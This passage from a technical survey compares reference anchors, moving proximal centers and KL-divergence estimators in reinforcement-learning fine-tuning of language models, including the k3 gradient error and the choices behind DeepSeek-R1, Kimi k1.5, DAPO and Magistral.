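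MPO stores only one additional model, because Wang and colleagues use the same frozen copy as opponent and reference and replace it after each round. Sharing the copy works only with a moving anchor, because with a fixed one the opponent would always be the original model, and the policy would learn to beat that one opponent. A fixed anchor with the current policy as the opponent also requires only one additional model, so developers can save memory without giving up the limit on rare outputs.

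| Method | Copies besides the trained policy | Main settings added to β |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an anchor | Anchor, plus a value model | Clipping limit |
| DAR | Anchor | Anchor share, cap on weights |
| INPO | None during a round, if both references score the responses first | λ, number of rounds |
| MPO | One, serving as anchor and opponent | Schedule for λ, length of a round |
| Nash-MD | Anchor, which also takes part in generation | Mixture weight |
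| EGPO | Anchor, plus the saved state before the provisional step | Step size |
| Nash Prox | Anchor and averaged center, or two adapters | λ, speed of the average |

### Sampling from a mixture of two models

Using the interpolated reference as the center of a penalty takes little compute, because its normalizing factor drops out of the gradient. Nash-MD also uses this reference as the opponent, which requires additional compute to sample text from it.

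A language model generates one token at a time, but the exact mixture's next-token probabilities are infeasible to compute because they depend on how closely the anchor's and the current policy's probabilities match over every possible continuation. As an approximation, Munos and colleagues average the two models' next-token scores (logits) at each position, using the mixture weights, and sample from the result. This normalizes at each token separately instead of once for the whole response.

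A small original example shows how token-by-token sampling differs from sampling the exact mixture. Suppose two models each choose opening A or B with equal probability. After A, they assign the same probabilities to every continuation. After B, one model continues with C 90% of the time and the other continues with D 90% of the time. With equal weights, token-by-token sampling picks A 50% of the time, but the exact mixture picks it 62.5% of the time because the geometric average gives less weight to continuations on which the models' probabilities differ. With a weight of 0.125 on the anchor, the value that did best in the summarization experiment, the exact mixture picks A 55% of the time.

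The gap between the token-by-token version and the exact one can grow with response length. If the normalizing factor averages 0.99 per token along a 200-token response, the token-by-token version gives that response about 7.5 times too much weight relative to one on which the models agree throughout. Nash-MD's convergence proof requires the opponent and the center of the penalty to be the same policy, but under this approximation they differ. Munos and colleagues leave the analysis of the difference to future work, and nobody appears to have measured how much it affects training.

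The approximation is also slow because generating each token requires a pass through both models. Tiapkin and colleagues named this sampling as the main bottleneck when they left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments. They also left out EGPO, which has to return to its starting point after each provisional step, so the available code repeatedly moved the optimizer state out of GPU memory and back. They estimated that each method would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, or about 9,000 for the same nine configurations the baselines received.

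These overheads come from particular implementations, and better software could reduce them. Nash-MD's doubled generation is harder to avoid than EGPO's memory transfers, but EGPO unavoidably needs two rounds of gradients for each full step. Tiapkin and colleagues also object that the policy-gradient form of EGPO requires responses drawn uniformly from all possible ones, which for a language model are strings of random tokens.

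Zhou and colleagues make the opposite criticism of methods with an inner loop. In theory, each round of such a method minimizes a loss completely, but in practice developers have enough compute for only a few gradient steps, and the errors carry over into later rounds. They designed EGPO so that each update is a single gradient step. A method must therefore either take two half-steps or approximate an inner problem. Nash Prox approximates the inner problem in the way that takes the least compute, by letting the center trail behind the policy.

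### More coefficients to tune

A second penalty adds a coefficient to tune, and trying three values for it triples the number of training runs in a full grid search. Tiapkin and colleagues avoided part of this by fixing λ at ten times β, but varying the speed of the center alone still tripled the number of configurations for Nash Prox.

DAR's results changed little across the total KL weights that He and colleagues tried, but depended much more on the anchor share α. A cap of 20 on DAR's weights did best on average. That value came from an older method of the same family, so a developer could have started from it without a search. In MPO, the step size falls linearly from 1 to zero over each round, so λ rises from 1 without limit. The length of the round therefore also determines how fast the steps shrink. In Nash-MD's exact algorithm, the step size and β determine the mixture weight, but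 the neural-network version sets it separately from β.

### KL terms with the wrong gradient

Tuning β accomplishes little if the program penalizes something else. No program can sum over all possible texts, so training software estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. With δ = log( π(y)/π_0(y) ), the three usual estimators are

k1 = δ, k2 = δ²/2, and k3 = e^{−δ} + δ − 1.

The averages of k1 and k3 over responses from π equal KL(π‖π_0), while the average of k2 only approximates it. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than k1.

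PPO traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt instead of training a value model. It adds the estimate to the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, and the software then differentiates the loss automatically.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the second choice generally gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the KL divergence in two ways, by changing the estimate for each response and by changing how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation of the sampled estimate captures only the first effect. With k1 in the loss, this effect averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy.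 With k3 in the loss, the first effect averages to the gradient of KL(π_0‖π), the divergence with its arguments swapped.

The swapped divergence is also zero only at π = π_0, so it still pulls the policy toward the anchor. But it balances the reward at a different policy. For a response treated as a single choice, Tang and Munos give the new solution as

π(y) = β π_0(y) / ( c − r(y) ),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example with β = 0.2, the intended solution gives the responses 26%, 32% and 43%. The swapped penalty gives 18%, 4% and 78% (an original calculation, like the others in this subsection). The policy ends at a KL divergence of 3.10 from the anchor instead of 1.67. Its expected reward is 0.80, while the best policy at that distance would earn 0.83.

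The consequences for rare bad outputs are worse. Suppose one response's reward exceeds every other response's by R. The swapped penalty raises that response's probability above 1 − β/R, however rare it was under the anchor. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, an output that the anchor produces once in a million responses would end at about 50%, compared with 7.4 in a million under the intended penalty. The swapped penalty still limits the probability of such outputs to some extent, but only if β is larger than R.

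KL(π_0‖π) penalizes a policy for giving low probability to responses the anchor often produced, but it barely depends on what the policy produces instead. Moving half of all probability to a one-in-a-million response gives a divergence of 6.2 under the intended KL(π‖π_0), but only 0.69 under the swapped version, which would also give 0.69 for a one-in-a-billion response. The swapped penalty does preserve variety. With β = 0.2 and R = 1, no response can fall below a sixth of its original probability. That is useful, but it isn't what developers want from an anchor when they worry about rare harms.

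The moving center does not repair this, because its penalty still vanishes once the policy settles.

Text is more complicated because programs usually apply the estimator to each token. Tang and Munos point out that even a correct gradient for every token leaves out the effect of early tokens on the divergence at later ones. MPO's exact next-token divergences also leave out this effect if the software differentiates them directly. With k3, the result is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses, so the formula above is only a guide for text. The same insensitivity to rarity still remains at each token.

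In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | The intended one | Stable, with the best accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
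| k3 in the reward | The intended one minus the swapped one | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | The swapped one | Stable, but less accurate |

At least for single choices, the third row collapses because the policy is minimizing KL(π‖π_0) − KL(π_0‖π). This difference has no lower limit, because the second term grows without bound as the policy's probability of any choice the anchor could make approaches zero. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss cancels the KL(π_0‖π) terms, which is why Shah and colleagues find that this combination recovers the correct gradient.

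With β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by 19% on science questions outside the training subject and 6% on mathematics. For Llama, the gains were about 4% on the science questions and 16% on mathematics. These are relative improvements, averaged over a few test sets. They support using correct gradients by default, but they don't measure how well either version preserves the original model's behavior.

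The error matters less when the policy stays close to its anchor. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.001 and found that k3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave nearly the same reward at each KL divergence, probably because the two divergences are almost equal when the policy is near the anchor. The results differed when the task was to bring an 8B model close to a dissimilar 70B model. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 made little progress. This second result may better predict what happens in long training runs that move far from the anchor.

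Diffusion language models, which generate text by gradual refinement, show similar symptoms. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden gradient spikes with k3 in the loss and uncontrolled drift with k1, while training with k2 stayed stable. This agrees with the theory, since k2 in the loss gives the right gradient on average even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise with an unbiased gradient estimate that uses the whole next-token distribution instead of only the sampled token.

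Most of the two-penalty methods avoid the error by design. INPO and Nash Prox minimize a squared difference of log-ratios, which behaves like k2. Dual-PPO subtracts its penalties from the advantage, and DAR turns them into fixed weights. The risk is greatest when a developer adds a second penalty to an existing GRPO program by copying the code for the first.

Such programs were still common in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning for language models, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation has k3 in the loss and that the KL term barely regularizes at a reasonable β. The guide recommends moving the penalty into the reward until libraries adopt a correction that multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the response was generated. Differentiating that ratio restores the missing effect, but only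 token by token.

DeepSeek's developers, however, have objected to PPO's per-token penalty in the reward because its total grows with the length of the response, which could discourage long chains of reasoning. The total does grow, but so does the KL divergence of the whole response, which adds up over its tokens. A developer who finds the penalty too large could lower β without changing what the anchor means.

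### What developers chose

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made RLHF standard in 2022, combined PPO's clipping with a KL penalty toward a fixed anchor to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) traces the k1 KL estimator to InstructGPT and the k3 estimator to DeepSeekMath, the 2024 model for which DeepSeek introduced GRPO. DeepSeekMath kept clipping but moved the KL term from the reward into the loss to make advantages simpler to calculate. The iterative form of GRPO already replaced the reference with the latest policy at the start of each round.

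Replacing the reference policy during training became routine with reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps for a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each round of generation produced 8,192 answers, enough for 16 updates. Clipping therefore compared the current policy with one at most 16 updates old, while the KL penalty compared it with one up to 400 updates old. After the first 400 steps, neither used the original model. DeepSeek's developers describe replacing the reference as a balance between exploration and stability. A run of 10,000 steps would use 25 successive references, and with exact optimization they would act like one fixed reference with a coefficient of 0.00004.

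*Kimi k1.5* (Moonshot AI, 2025) derives its method from mirror descent and penalizes distance only from the policy at the start of the current iteration, so it has a moving proximal center but no fixed anchor. *ProRL* (NVIDIA, 2025), which studies prolonged training for reasoning, keeps the KL penalty but resets its reference policy from time to time, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate the loss over a long run and progress stalls.

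Other recipes removed the KL term. Yu and colleagues (2025), who built the open training system DAPO, argue that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting that distance is unnecessary. Mistral's report on its *Magistral* reasoning models (2025) adds that the policy diverged substantially even with the term, and that keeping a copy of the reference model did not justify the computation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the term on the grounds that a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate when the policy moves far from the original model.

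DeepSeek later took a middle position in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It corrected k3 with the probability ratio described above and set the penalty's strength separately for each domain. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better.

| Model or system | Restraint toward the recent policy | KL reference | Developers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Clipping | Fixed | Avoid over-optimizing the reward model |
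| DeepSeekMath | Clipping | Replaced each round in iterative training | Simpler advantages with KL in the loss |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B run | Clipping | Replaced every 400 steps | Balance exploration and stability |
| Kimi k1.5 | KL-based penalty | Replaced every iteration | Follows from mirror descent |
| ProRL | Clipping | Reset from time to time | The penalty comes to dominate the loss |
| DAPO | Clipping with a looser upper limit | None | Long reasoning requires large changes |
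| Magistral | Clipping with a looser upper limit | None | The policy diverges anyway; cost of the copy |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Clipping | Kept, with a strength set by domain | Domains need different strengths |

None of these recipes combines a lasting anchor with an explicit KL penalty toward the recent policy. The closest ones keep the anchor but use clipping instead of the penalty. All the developers limited the size of each step, even when they dropped the anchor, which suggests that they regard the two functions as separate.

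Experiments partly support weakening the anchor on checkable tasks. Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave higher accuracy in mathematics with both stable combinations. In their asynchronous experiments, however, where the model that writes the answers lagged 5 to 20 updates behind the one in training, training without a KL penalty could become unstable. A penalty toward the original model with β = 0.005 prevented this, a role usually assigned to the proximal center. Shah and colleagues also note that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty, so stability in this setting does not require a permanent anchor.

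A model trained with a checkable reward may still need the anchor. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained models to judge answers, using GRPO and rewards computed by rules. When the KL coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some groups of test questions, including ordinary chat and harmlessness, and became biased toward other domains. The rules covered only part of what the developers wanted the model to keep doing well.

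As with the mathematics checkers discussed earlier, accurate rewards on one task do not protect behavior on other tasks. This remains a concern even though the policy moved far from the reference anyway. By the estimates above, the reference copy needs only about an eighth of the trained policy's memory and one forward pass per response.

The coefficients in these reports are also hard to compare. A β of 0.001 has a different effect with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. *What Broke & Why* warns that the same recipe gives different results in three popular libraries because they average the loss over tokens and responses differently. To judge how strong an anchor was, a reader needs the coefficient, the estimator, its place in the objective, the averaging rule and the reset schedule.

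Published recipes show what developers chose for models they considered good enough to release. They rarely include a second full-scale run with the other choice, so they can't show what an anchor would have preserved or prevented. The sample is also mostly limited to open-weight models and reasoning systems, while the developers of the leading closed models have not published most of their training recipes.
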